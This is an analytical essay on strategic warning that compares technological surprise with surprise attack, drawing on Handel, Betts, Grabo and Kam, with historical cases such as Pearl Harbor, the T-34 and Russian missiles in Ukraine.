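# Technological surprise and surprise attack as two problems of strategic warning

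## Strategic warning, and the ways a defender can be surprised

Strategic warning is notice of a coming threat that reaches a state's leaders early enough for them to change their plans, forces or policy. Providing it is one of the main jobs of an intelligence service. Writers on war and intelligence say a state is surprised when it meets a threat unprepared, either because no warning came or because the warning changed nothing. Most of them have written about military attack, and their standard case is the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. But a state can also be surprised by a rival's technology, if it finds out too late that the rival has built something it cannot counter.

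Surprise attack and technological surprise seem to be different mistakes. A surprise attack is one whose occurrence, time, place or manner the victim did not expect or was not ready for. Technological surprise is a disadvantage that a state suffers because an adversary has a technology, or uses one in a new way, that the state is not ready to counter. In the 1980s, the American political scientist Richard Betts wrote an influential account of surprise attack, and Michael Handel, a historian of strategy and intelligence, wrote influential accounts of both. It is not obvious whether the two mistakes have different causes and so call for different precautions. Governments now face this question again over artificial intelligence, where a rival's systems may improve faster than outsiders expect.

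In *Theory of Surprise*, a lecture that draws largely on Handel, Wirtz explains why anyone gambles on surprise. A surprised opponent does not fight back, so for a while the attacker has to deal only with distance and supplies. That lets a weak side attempt what it could never manage against an alert enemy. The benefit rarely lasts. On 11 September 2001, the passengers on the fourth hijacked airliner learned from telephone calls what was probably going to happen to them, and they stopped the hijackers from completing the mission.

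### Strategic and tactical warning

Cynthia Grabo worked as an intelligence analyst for the US government from 1942 to 1980, mostly on warning. Her book *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002) condenses a classified handbook she wrote in the early 1970s. She acknowledges that strategic warning has no single accepted definition, but uses the term to mean the earliest possible warning, sometimes weeks or months ahead, that an adversary will probably use force. Tactical warning is notice to a front-line commander, through radar or other sensors, that the attacking forces are already on the move, which leaves hours or at best days. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. Grabo asks which term would fit a warning given in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968 that Soviet troops would enter Czechoslovakia, as they did that night.

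Strategic and tactical warning differ in more than lead time. A strategic warning is a judgment about whether an attack is probable, and a tactical warning is a judgment that it is about to happen. American doctrine long conflated the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's dictionary defined strategic warning as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", and a national estimate of 1966 expected only a few hours' notice of a Soviet attack, if any. Grabo disagreed in *Strategic Warning*, an article from the same period as the handbook, arguing that the signs are often clearer early on than just before the attack. Large troop movements happen early and are hard to hide, but the last steps, such as staff conferences, the issue of ammunition and the final order, leave little for an outsider to see. Attackers also change their dates. In one study of 162 operations with a fixed start date, 44 per cent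 began late and about 5 per cent began early.

The Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945 shows the difference between strategic and tactical warning. Japan had strategic warning. Its officers watched the Soviet build-up for about seven months, judged correctly that an attack would come, and worked out that the Soviet army would be ready at any time after 1 August. But they had no tactical warning, or immediate notice, of the assault, which began around midnight on the night of 8 August. South Korea and the United States had neither kind of warning when North Korea invaded in June 1950.

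Davis (2003), a research scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes tactical from strategic warning slightly differently. For him, tactical warning concerns who will strike in a specific incident, and where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns changes in the general level or character of the danger, and its purpose is to get defences built before anyone knows which incident is coming, much as a householder can buy better locks, lights and an alarm without knowing when a burglar will come. Weapons appear in both categories. Davis lists a "menacing weapons breakthrough" among the incidents for tactical warning, but assigns "changes in enemy mechanisms for inflicting damage" to strategic warning. A new weapon is hard to place in categories designed for attacks, because the incident could be either the day the weapon first works or the day somebody fires it.

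In "strategic warning", the word "strategic" refers to lead time and generality, but in "strategic surprise" many writers use it for the size of the consequences. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) therefore counts Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September as strategic surprises. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that both were tactical surprises by the CIA's definition. The lead time of a strategic warning can also be years rather than months, and most weapons programmes run for years too. Australian governments used to count on a "ten-year window of strategic warning time", but a thesis on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, quotes the official admission that they no longer can.

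Analysts watch for threats by tracking indicators, such as a call-up of reservists. An indicator is an observable event that is more likely if the feared development is under way than if it is not. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 study of Pearl Harbor shaped most later work, described the difficulty in terms from communications engineering. Signals are evidence that points to what the enemy is about to do, and noise is the irrelevant, ambiguous or planted information that arrives with it. Signals are hard to tell from noise until after the event, when everyone knows what to look for. Ikani's reworking of the warning literature, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), still lists weak or drowned-out signals among the standard obstacles. Grabo recalls, for example, that for at least a year before the invasion of South Korea, about one report a month alleged that the North would attack on a stated date,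 and the June report looked no more credible than the others. The earlier reports were false alarms, a term that covers both mistaken warnings and warnings of attacks that the attacker called off.

### Capability and intention

Capability is what an actor is able to do with the means it has or can build within a stated time. Intention is what the actor has decided, or would decide, to do with that capability. Defence analysts commonly multiply the two. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the habit to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who put it this way:

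Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer, writing about disarmament, wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced the first factor. Greenhough notes that the Cold War threat instead faded because the second factor shrank when the Soviet Union fell.

Perceived threat is the product of estimated capability and estimated intent, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 (the numbers are only illustrative, since intent has no unit of measurement). A rival with an estimated capability of 0.9 and an estimated intent of 0.05 gives a perceived threat of 0.045, and so does a rival with those two values swapped. The defender relaxes equally in both cases, but the estimates go wrong in different ways. If the first rival's true intent is 0.8, the threat is 0.72, sixteen times the estimate, and a single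 meeting of the rival's leaders could have caused the change. Capability seldom rises that quickly, because the rival has to design, build and test the technology, so a defender who suddenly discovers a high capability has probably been wrong for some time.

China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 is a case in which the defender put the attacker's intent near zero. American commanders knew that China had troops within reach. When President Truman and General MacArthur met on 15 October, both thought intervention unlikely, and the advance towards the Chinese border continued without defensive preparations until the Chinese offensive on 26 November. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, is an example of capability being put near zero. Washington already treated the Soviet Union as its chief adversary, but the bomb came years earlier than American intelligence had expected.

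Because capability and intent are multiplied, a defender who puts intent near zero has little reason to study capability. US intelligence collected too little on North Korea before June 1950, and Grabo blames this mainly on disbelief that an attack would come. The mistaken estimate of intent therefore also limited the evidence about capability.

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate an enemy's capabilities and not its intentions, because intentions can't be counted the way divisions can. Grabo accepts the rule for a field commander, who should prepare for whatever the enemy can do, but rejects it for governments. She also disputes the premise that capabilities are easier to judge than intentions. Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the November offensive were probably at least double most estimates. In the 1950s Washington made the opposite error and considerably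 overestimated Soviet missile forces, the so-called missile gap. Supplies are even harder to estimate than troops or weapons, because analysts often just assume that the ammunition and fuel moved up with the troops. Intentions, meanwhile, are sometimes plain. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could tell from the Allied build-up across the Channel that an invasion was coming.

That last example also exposes a weakness in Singer's formula. A build-up on that scale is evidence of both intent and capability, so an analyst cannot estimate the two factors separately and then multiply them. *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Oren, 2025) raises a different objection. It draws on leaders' memoirs and diaries to suggest that their sense of danger fluctuates from moment to moment and is not merely a calculation of capabilities and intentions. That may well be true of how leaders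 feel, but the formula is still useful for asking which factor is keeping a threat estimate low.

### Dimensions of surprise

Two classifications of surprise recur in the literature. Ephraim Kam's *Surprise Attack* lists four things that can surprise a victim. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), which draws on more than a hundred cases of surprise and deception, lists five modes. *Prediction and Intelligence*, the opening chapter of Meir Finkel's *On Flexibility*, sets out both lists, which closely match.

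| What the victim misjudges | Kam | Whaley | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack will come | The attack itself | Intention | China in Korea, 1950 |
| When it will come | Timing | Time | Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941 |
| Where it will fall | Place | Place | Pearl Harbor, 1941 |
| How large the force will be | No separate heading | Strength | The German offensive in the Ardennes, 1944 |
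| By what means and methods | Method | Style | The Japanese torpedo at Pearl Harbor, 1941 |

Technology is in the bottom row of both lists, as one aspect of how an enemy fights. The same row includes doctrinal surprise, which is surprise at how an enemy uses forces and known weapons rather than at the weapons themselves. (Kam also separates ignorance of an innovation from failure to grasp the effect of a known one.) Finkel's chapter observes that, of all the types, technological and doctrinal surprise depend least on reading the enemy's intentions. Surprise in strength depends mostly on intentions, even though it concerns numbers. The Germans achieved it in the Ardennes by choosing to concentrate their forces at one point.

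Pearl Harbor appears in two rows, which both schemes allow. Cancian (2018), in *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, adds that surprise is rarely absolute, since victims have usually had some inkling but decided or acted too late. The main limit of both lists is that every row describes an attack, so neither has a place for the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, which was a surprise but not an attack. Cancian avoids this problem by listing technological, doctrinal and diplomatic surprise alongside surprise attack. Langan Riekhof and Lin likewise separate surprise attacks from new capabilities and from new uses of existing weapons. They have a further class for behaviour that contradicts expectations, which includes the Soviet satellite Sputnik of 1957 and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose models shocked Washington in 2025, because the surprise in each case was who had done it. Both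 cases could equally be called underestimates of a rival's capability, which seems the better description for a comparison with surprise attack.

### Four questions for comparing the two kinds

To foresee an attack, an analyst has to learn of a decision that only a few people may know about, and of the preparations that go with it. Foreseeing a new weapon requires judging whether it can work and whether the rival has the people, materials and time to make it. The analyst can work out some of this without spying, because physics is the same in both countries.

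How long a threat takes to develop determines how many chances a defender has to notice it, and whether there is time to respond afterwards. The Soviet build-up against Manchuria took more than half a year, but once troops are in position, the order to attack need only go out a few hours ahead. Weapons programmes usually take years, though the final step may be short.

An attacker can change the outcome after the defender has made an estimate. Hitler is said to have postponed his offensive in the west 29 times, so an agent's forecast could be correct when sent and false the next morning. A rival has less control over technological outcomes, because no government can make an unworkable device work by deciding that it will. But a rival can speed up, redirect or abandon a programme, and may do so in response to the defender's own. Thomas Schelling, whom *Prediction and Intelligence* quotes on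 the Soviet-American arms race, thought that by the end of a decade each side might be reacting to what the other had decided at the beginning.

Warning errors differ in how and when they are discovered. A missed attack is obvious at once. A false alarm is harder to confirm, because no attack follows either a mistaken warning or a correct warning of an attack that is then cancelled. An overestimate of a rival's capability can go uncorrected for a long time. The US intelligence community judged in 2002 that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and it took an invasion to establish, as Langan Riekhof and Lin recount, that there was no evidence of them on the ground. An underestimate lasts until a spy or a sensor exposes it, or until the rival tests, displays or uses the weapon, usually at a time of its own choosing.

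## Technological surprise: Handel's account and later classifications

In 1981 Michael Handel observed that nobody had published a theoretical study of technological surprise. His study, *Technological Surprise in War*, came out in 1987 in *Intelligence and National Security*, and his 1989 book *War, Strategy and Intelligence* reprinted it. The study's epigraph is a complaint that inventors do not know what soldiers want, while soldiers do not know how much science could do for them. Intelligence services can have the same problem. An officer who receives a report of a new gun may not understand what it could do, and an engineer who would understand may never get the report.

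### New weapons and missing countermeasures

Handel's cases, as later writers retell them, show how widely he used the term. *Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems* (Kott, 2018) repeats two from the Second World War. One was a new weapon, the acoustic torpedo, which steered towards the noise of a ship and which Germany introduced in 1943. The other was a new use of an existing weapon, when German crews in North Africa turned the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun on British tanks in 1941. *Preventing Technology Surprise* (National Academies, 2026), a study of US Army research, repeats another of Handel's cases, in which Britain confused German radar with chaff (strips of metal), a method the Germans had already tested themselves.

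The Germans knew how chaff worked, so it can hardly have astonished them. They suffered because they had no countermeasure ready, meaning a device, tactic or policy that removes or reduces the advantage of a new weapon. The British crews facing the torpedo and the gun suffered for the same reason, whether or not they had heard of these weapons beforehand. A state can therefore know about a weapon for years and still suffer technological surprise, which is why the definition is based on the disadvantage rather than the victim's astonishment.

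Handel drew a general rule from the chaff case. He wrote that more than one side will develop any important weapon that is feasible, and at about the same time, "given the universal logic of science". A government should therefore assume that the enemy knows as much as it does, and should not delay its own research for fear of giving the enemy ideas. This is sensible advice about secrecy, but it is weaker as a forecast. Physicists in several countries knew by 1940 that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible, but only the United States built one during the war. Shared science shows that a rival could build a weapon, but a defender who always assumes the rival has built one will sometimes prepare against weapons that don't exist.

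Rivals also mislead each other about their military capabilities. According to Finkel's *On Flexibility*, Handel divides such deception into two kinds. Some states hide their strength so that an enemy will underestimate them, as Germany did before 1933, the Soviet Union before 1941 and Israel before 1967. Others exaggerate it to deter, as Hitler and Mussolini did in the 1930s and the Soviet Union did later with its bombers and missiles. Finkel also cites Hecht, who adds the subtler aim of misleading an enemy about the enemy's own technology. An analyst who finds signs of deception therefore still has to work out whether the rival has more or less than it shows.

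### How the advantage wears away

A new weapon gives its owner an advantage only until the other side learns to counter it. Kott describes the victim's recovery as a series of steps, several of which usually happen at the same time. The victim has to notice that a new weapon is causing the losses. It then limits its exposure, even if that means fighting less effectively for a time, as American and Allied troops did when they fell back to defensive positions at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943. Meanwhile, its units improvise with whatever they have, and its engineers study the encounters for a weakness. Once something works, commanders have to tell every unit about it, supply the equipment and train people to use it.

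The advantage therefore lasts roughly as long as it takes to notice the weapon, devise an answer and distribute it. The acoustic torpedo lost its advantage soon, because British engineers quickly improved a noise-making device that ships towed behind them, and the torpedoes exploded harmlessly against it. The 88 mm gun kept its advantage much longer. The British collected so little intelligence on their early tank losses that they remained unaware of the gun for several months after its first use. They had excellent anti-aircraft guns in North Africa, but according to Handel an inflexible regimental culture stopped them from firing these at tanks. Kott's later example is the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile that Afghan guerrillas began using against Soviet helicopters in 1986. Soviet forces took about 18 months to adapt, partly because their junior officers had little freedom to improvise.

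In these cases the length of the advantage depended at least as much on the victim's habits as on the quality of the weapon. That makes technological surprise hard to forecast even for the attacker, which can't test how quickly an enemy army will learn as easily as it can test a gun.

For the surprise to matter, the weapon also has to do a lot of damage before the enemy can counter it, which takes either large numbers or a very large effect from each one. At the end of the Second World War, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, Germany had too few jet aircraft to make much difference to the Allied air forces. Its V-1 cruise missiles and V-2 ballistic missiles needed more potent warheads to change the politics of the war. These were real technical advances, and the Allies worried about what might come next, but Germany still lost.

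### Bonen on secrecy and disbelief

Large quantities of equipment, however, are hard to hide, as Zeev Bonen, a former head of Israel's Armament Development Authority, argued in an unpublished paper that Handel cited in 1981. Bonen thought that technological surprise "out of the blue" was rare, if not impossible, and that the secrets kept longest involve small quantities of equipment. His examples were the American U-2 spy plane, the atomic bomb and the Allied breaking of Enigma, the German cipher machine.

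All three examples could achieve a great deal in small numbers. A handful of aircraft could photograph a country, and two bombs destroyed two cities. Tanks and fighters are needed at the front by the hundred, which requires factories, suppliers and training schools, so many people know about them. If Bonen is right, most weapons cannot be both plentiful and secret for long, and a defender should worry most about the few that are effective in small numbers.

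Bonen thought the surprise was avoidable even in the cases of long secrecy. He considered the weakest link to be leaders' acceptance of intelligence, rather than its collection or analysis. His main example was the launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957, which shocked the American public even though Soviet sources had openly announced the plan several times. Bonen concluded that there had been no intelligence surprise. Americans believed so firmly in their own technological lead that they discounted the announcements. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the creation of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958 among the results of the launch.

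Handel thought that Bonen's findings pointed to a pattern of failure much like the one in military and diplomatic surprise. If so, the two problems of warning are more alike than they seem, since in both the evidence arrives and leaders reject it. But Sputnik is a favourable case for this argument, because the Soviet government wanted credit for a satellite and had good reason to advertise it, whereas governments do not usually advertise new weapons. Public announcements are also weak evidence when a government boasts often, so some of the American disbelief may have been reasonable. Kott, writing about weapons in wartime, says that intelligence services commonly miss a development altogether. Bonen's claim is best taken as true of large, slow programmes with a public side, and is much less certain for a device that a small team can finish in secret.

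### What the victim failed to know

Later classifications differ mainly in what the victim is assumed to have missed. Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982) separates technical from doctrinal surprise. The 88 mm gun would be a doctrinal surprise under this division, although Handel treated it as a technological one. The labels overlap whenever an old weapon in a new role has an effect that the victim can't counter, and the choice between them matters little.

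According to *On Flexibility*, Kam classifies technological surprises by what the victim knew. Some victims are unaware of an innovation, as the Americans were of the Japanese torpedo at Pearl Harbor. Others know of it but misjudge it because the enemy uses it in unexpected numbers or in an unexpected way. Egypt did this with the Sagger anti-tank missile against Israel in 1973, and Israel did it with the air strikes that destroyed the Egyptian air force in the opening hours of the 1967 war.

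The US Defense Intelligence Agency has a finer scheme with four types, which the National Academies published in a 2009 symposium report and used again in 2026. One type is a major breakthrough in science or engineering, such as the American stealth aircraft that Soviet air defences could not reliably detect. The agency considers this type rare, and stealth aircraft are an imperfect example because their design rested on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. The Soviet Union had the underlying theory but did not see how American engineers could use it.

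Another of the agency's types is the revelation of a secret advance, where the technology need not be new but nobody expected the rival to have it. The National Academies illustrate it with the Bombe, a machine that helped Britain read Enigma messages. "Revelation" is an odd word for this case, because Britain kept the Bombe secret until the mid-1970s, about three decades after the war. Germany suffered the disadvantage without discovering it at the time, whereas the victim of a surprise attack always finds out.

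The agency also recognises surprise at the speed of a rival's progress, and gives the example of Britain's lead over Germany in radar during the Battle of Britain. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, has a closely related category called rapid fielding (John and Stein, 2010, *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*). The victim may know that a system is under development but misjudge when troops will have it. John and Stein blame a habit of assuming that adversaries take as long to field equipment as the Pentagon does. This is an example of mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will reason about or solve a problem as one would oneself.

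The agency's remaining type is the creative use of available technology. Germany invaded France in 1940 without the heavy tanks it later built. It gained its advantage by grouping the tanks it had into armoured divisions, supported by infantry and aircraft, and concentrating them at weak points in the French line. The Defense Science Board calls this operational innovation, and John and Stein add that signs of it often appear beforehand in an adversary's written doctrine or exercises.

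The Board also distinguished between "known" and "surprising" surprises. Known surprises are the few dangers that a government should have seen coming but did not adequately prepare for. In 2008 the Board listed attacks in space, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons as known surprises. Surprising surprises lie among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities, with weaker evidence for each, and no country has the resources to prepare for all of them. John and Stein thought that governments usually imagine the danger in both cases, and that the greater failure lies in not deciding which dangers to act on.

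Kott reaches a similar view through a different argument. A rival can choose among so many lines of research that even the richest country could not afford defences against every possible weapon. He therefore favours spending on the means to recover, such as flexible units, spare equipment and people with varied skills. He admits that the victim still takes losses before it adapts, and that officials with tight budgets may use the promise of later improvisation as an excuse for buying nothing now.

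Langan Riekhof and Lin's scheme, published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford in May 2026, is the widest. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and so requires a major response. Their categories follow the life of a technology. A surprise may come from revolutionary science, the timing of an advance, a new application, the speed of adoption, long-term side effects, or a combination with other technologies. Their examples of long-term effects include the printing press and asbestos, neither of which involved an adversary.

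| What the victim failed to know | Kam and Betts | Defense Intelligence Agency | Defense Science Board | Hoover Institution | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That anyone could build the device | Unawareness (Kam); technical (Betts) | Breakthrough | New technology | Revolutionary science | Stealth aircraft |
| That the rival had it | Unawareness (Kam); technical (Betts) | Secret advance | New technology | No separate heading | The Bombe |
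| How soon the rival would have it | No separate heading | Speed of progress | Rapid fielding | Timing | The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 |
| What a known technology could do in new hands or a new role | Misjudged effect (Kam); doctrinal (Betts) | Creative use | Operational innovation | New application | German armoured divisions, 1940 |
| Which dangers deserved action | No heading | No heading | "Known" and "surprising" surprises | No heading | Sputnik, on Bonen's reading |
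| How far a technology would spread and what would follow | No heading | No heading | No heading | Adoption, side effects, combinations | The printing press |

The Defense Intelligence Agency, John and Stein, and Langan Riekhof and Lin all describe the first row of the table as uncommon, and Bonen said much the same decades earlier. Their agreement is some evidence, but the four findings are not independent because they draw on many of the same Second World War and Cold War cases. If they are right, a defender will usually have heard of the technology that surprises it, and will mainly need to guard against misjudging who has the technology, how soon they will have it, and what they will do with it.

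The Hoover scheme also has the weakness that its classification depends partly on how leaders choose to react, since a surprise counts as strategic only if it requires a major response. Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that this makes the classification somewhat discretionary. If two countries were equally unprepared for the same weapon, only the one that reorganised its forces afterwards would clearly have suffered a strategic surprise. For a comparison with surprise attack, it is easier to ask whether an adversary's technology put the victim at a disadvantage.

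### The T-34, a surprise without a plan

The Soviet T-34 is a standard example of technological surprise. When the German army met it in the summer of 1941, the T-34 was, in Kott's description, nearly invulnerable to German tanks. The Soviet Union had not planned to surprise anyone with the tank that summer. Germany chose the date of its invasion and caught the Soviet forces unprepared, in one of the most successful surprise attacks in history, but the German army then met a technological surprise in the T-34.

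*On Flexibility* allows for such cases, since a victim's own faulty assessment can lead to surprise even when the enemy never intended it. Soviet secrecy did play some part in the surprise of the T-34, and Handel listed the Soviet Union before 1941 among the states that hid their strength. But most armies keep the details of a new tank secret, and doing so does not amount to a plan to surprise an invader. A definition that required the adversary to intend surprise would therefore exclude the T-34. Langan Riekhof and Lin find that the perpetrator of a strategic surprise has usually meant to catch its rival off guard, but they do not require this intent in their definition of technological surprise.

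The T-34 therefore shows how the two problems of warning differ. The surprise did not come from a decision to attack, so even a perfect source on Stalin's intentions would not have warned the Germans about the tank. They needed to know what Soviet factories were making and how thick the armour was.

The case also counts against Bonen. The Red Army had roughly a thousand T-34s by the time of the invasion, which was a large production run, and Germany still failed to take account of them. Disbelief may explain this better than secrecy, since the German leadership had a low opinion of Soviet industry. The tank also didn't save the Soviet Union from disaster in the short term. German forces reached the outskirts of Moscow before the end of the year, even though their own tanks could not counter it well.

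### Weapons that do worse than feared

All the schemes in the table assume that the victim underestimated something, but observers can also be surprised when a weapon they feared turns out to be ordinary. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, studied both overestimation and underestimation in the war between Russia and Ukraine. He selected weapons by category rather than reputation, examining four long-range precision-strike weapons that Russia used for the first time in this war. For each, he compared what officials, analysts and scholars had expected, how the weapon performed, and how they talked about it afterwards. His sources were government reports, academic work and statements in the press, mostly from Russia's adversaries in NATO.

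In 2018 President Putin presented the Kinzhal, an air-launched missile, as hypersonic. The term is used loosely for missiles that can manoeuvre and fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Western commentators expected the Kinzhal to transform warfare. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 2020 that "there is no defense against hypersonic" weapons. Russia first fired Kinzhals in March 2022, at supply depots that older missiles could have hit just as well, and American officials soon said the missile had changed little. In May 2023 Ukraine shot one down with a Patriot air-defence system, using a type of interceptor that dates from the late 1990s. According to later reports, about a quarter of Ukraine's attempts to shoot down Kinzhals succeeded.

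After that result, many commentators decided that the Kinzhal was not truly hypersonic, rather than doubting hypersonic weapons in general. They transferred their fears to the Tsirkon, a faster cruise missile, which Russia apparently first used against Kyiv in February 2024. By the end of that year Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of the Tsirkons fired, partly because the missile slows down as it dives through dense air towards its target. Commentators then revised their view of the Tsirkon as well.

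The Oreshnik surprised people differently, because they had hardly any expectations of it. A 1987 treaty had banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ballistic missiles of its class, and neither country had deployed one for decades. When Russia fired an Oreshnik at a factory in Dnipro in November 2024, Ukrainian officials at first took it for an intercontinental missile, and early reports stressed that it could carry a nuclear warhead. The damage was limited. Analysts soon described the missile as old technology in a new arrangement, and a US official said it would not be "a game changer".

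Observers made the opposite mistake with the UMPK, a cheap kit of wings and satellite guidance that turns an old unguided bomb into a glide bomb with a range of about 70 kilometres. Glide bombs date from the Second World War, and when Russia began using the kits in early 2023, some analysts took them as a sign that it was running out of better weapons. The bombs proved very effective. They are small, slow and unpowered, so they give off little heat and are hard to find on radar, and Russian aircraft can release them from beyond the reach of many air defences. Ukraine has had little success stopping them. Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025, and NATO held an innovation competition to find a countermeasure.

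Tracy concludes that opinions about all four weapons became less extreme once Russia had used them. Experts came to see the missiles as less revolutionary than they had feared and the glide bomb as more useful than they had thought. He calls this process normalisation and expects it to be typical of new weapons other than nuclear ones. He finds a precedent in poison gas, which many people before the First World War imagined as a weapon without a defence. Soldiers learned to protect themselves with masks or even urine-soaked rags, and by the end of the war the combatants regarded gas as not very different from high explosive.

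The evidence for the four weapons is good, but the general claim is based on one class of weapon, from one country, in one war. Tracy had a fair reason to leave out small drones, which carry much less explosive and do a different job. But they have among the strongest claims of any weapons in this war to have changed how armies fight, and he cites them elsewhere as an effective technology that analysts failed to anticipate. Public statements are also difficult to use as evidence, because Western officials who called a missile unimportant may have meant it but also had a motive to calm their own public. Finally, a weapon can be normal and still do great harm. If Ukraine stops a quarter of the Kinzhals it tries to intercept, the other three-quarters get through.

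Tracy counts any large gap between expectation and performance as technological surprise. The narrower definition, which requires a disadvantage, easily covers the glide bomb, which Kam would have classed as a known innovation whose effect the victim misjudged. It does not cover the Kinzhal's failure to live up to its reputation, which is better described as an overestimate of capability. A government that overestimates a weapon may waste money on defences or give way to a threat it could have resisted, but its troops do not face a weapon they cannot counter.

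## Surprise attack: why the moment is missed

Bonen thought that technological warnings usually fail because leaders refuse to accept them. Richard Betts made much the same claim about surprise attack in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He blamed the major failures of warning mainly on the psychology of leaders. In his view, analysts had usually found the relevant evidence, and leaders had often heard a correct estimate and dismissed it.

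In *Surprise Attack*, Betts compared cases from the mid-twentieth century, including the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars, and found that the victims had repeatedly missed chances to react to plain warnings. He concluded that most major wars since 1939 had begun with a surprise attack, and that the victims usually had substantial evidence beforehand. He complained that scholars still kept asking how to collect more intelligence, when the harder problem was getting governments to respond to what they already had. Like Cancian, he thought surprise is a matter of degree, since a victim can be partly prepared.

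A government can be only half ready when an attack comes because each step between the first sign of it and a working defence takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts notice preparations 14 days before an attack. They need three days to agree on what they have seen, leaders need six more to accept it and order a mobilisation, and the mobilisation takes eight. The defence would be complete after 17 days, three days too late, and some units would still be on the road when the attack came. Sensors that gave two more days' notice would not close the gap, but halving the time leaders take to decide would.

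In practice the steps overlap, because analysts know what their leaders expect and leaders form opinions before the analysis arrives. Leaders are also short of time. Even as a junior member of the US National Security Council's staff, where he served briefly, Betts never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work.

Some of the disbelief Betts described was a reasonable response to weak evidence, so the word can make these leaders sound more foolish than they were. They faced Wohlstetter's problem of telling signals from noise before the event. Betts accepted this, and listed ambiguous evidence among the reasons analysts can never be certain.

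### Ambiguous evidence and false alarms

*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a meeting at which American military planners tried to agree on what an "unambiguous warning" of war would be. They argued for more than 90 minutes and ended further apart than they started. Many people in the US Defense Department nevertheless expect the intelligence agencies to provide such a warning.

They are likely to be disappointed partly because attacks are rare. Betts repeats a joke about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96 per cent of the time, but his forecasts were useless as warnings because they missed both wars.

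The same problem affects even a good indicator. Suppose that an attack is due on 1 day in 1,000, and that a certain indicator, such as a sudden change in radio codes, appears before 90 per cent of attacks and on only 5 per cent of quiet days. When the indicator appears, the chance of an attack is:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

Suppose there are 10 attacks in 10,000 days, and an indicator appears before 9 of them but also on about 500 of the 9,990 quiet days. It then gives about 55 false alarms for each true one, so the chance of an attack when it appears is 1.8 per cent. The indicator is still informative, since it makes an attack roughly 18 times as likely as before, but a leader who dismisses it will be right more than 98 per cent of the time.

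Analysts can do better by combining indicators. If a second indicator had the same error rates as the first and was independent of it, the estimated chance of an attack would rise to about 25 per cent. A third such indicator would raise it to about 85 per cent. But real indicators are seldom independent. A large military exercise produces troop movements, heavy radio traffic and full fuel depots all at once, so an analyst who counts them as three separate signs will overestimate the danger.

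A 1.8 per cent chance of a catastrophe may still justify a precaution if the loss it would prevent is more than about 56 times its cost. That is probably true of dispersing aircraft but may not be true of calling up reservists. But this indicator would appear about once every 20 days, and an army that went on alert that often would wear out its equipment, and its officers would stop taking the alerts seriously.

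False alarms also damage the reputations of the people who raise them. Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than they did that October, when it came. Betts learned from Handel that the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost much of his influence because of the May alarm. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, even when he was right.

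### Warnings that prevent the attack

A correct warning can also look like a false alarm. If a defender believes the warning and mobilises, the attacker may lose the advantage of surprise and call off the operation, and the analysts who predicted an attack then appear to have been wrong. Betts takes this paradox from Avi Shlaim, a historian of the 1973 war, who wrote that intelligence successes "may be indistinguishable from failures".

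Cancelled attacks could make an indicator look much worse than it is. In the example above, 9 attacks followed the indicator in 10,000 days. If the defender's alerts had led the attacker to cancel 6 of them, the record would show only 3 attacks after more than 500 alarms. The indicator would seem a third as good as it was, and officials would have a reason to stop using it even though it was helping to prevent attacks.

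According to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College that interviewed Betts in a podcast, intelligence services thwart far more attacks than they miss, but the successes get less attention. This is plausible for terrorism, where police can arrest plotters and seize their explosives. It is much harder to confirm for wars between states, because a government that decides not to attack rarely says so, and an intelligence service can always claim that its warning was the reason. Historians can sometimes settle the matter from the would-be attacker's archives, but only decades later.

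Warnings about weapons have less of this problem. If German intelligence had reported correctly on the T-34 in early 1941, the Soviet Union would still have had the tanks, and German officers could have confirmed the report when they met one.

### Deception

An attacker can deliberately make the defender's evidence worse. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, distinguishes deception that confuses a victim from deception that misleads. A deceiver who wants to confuse adds plausible possibilities until the victim delays or spreads its forces thinly. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, for example, the Allies pretended to threaten Scandinavia, the Balkans and several parts of France, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. A year earlier, the British hid the date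 of the invasion of Sicily partly by pretending twice to postpone invasions they never meant to carry out.

One kind of deception builds up a single wrong answer until the victim is sure of it. Germany could not hide the troops it gathered on the Soviet border in 1941, so it passed them off as part of an exercise for an invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Hitler to present demands before attacking, as he had done with Czechoslovakia and Poland. This expectation seems to have started as an international rumour, which the Germans noticed and encouraged. Dozens of accurate clues still reached Moscow, but Stalin explained them away.

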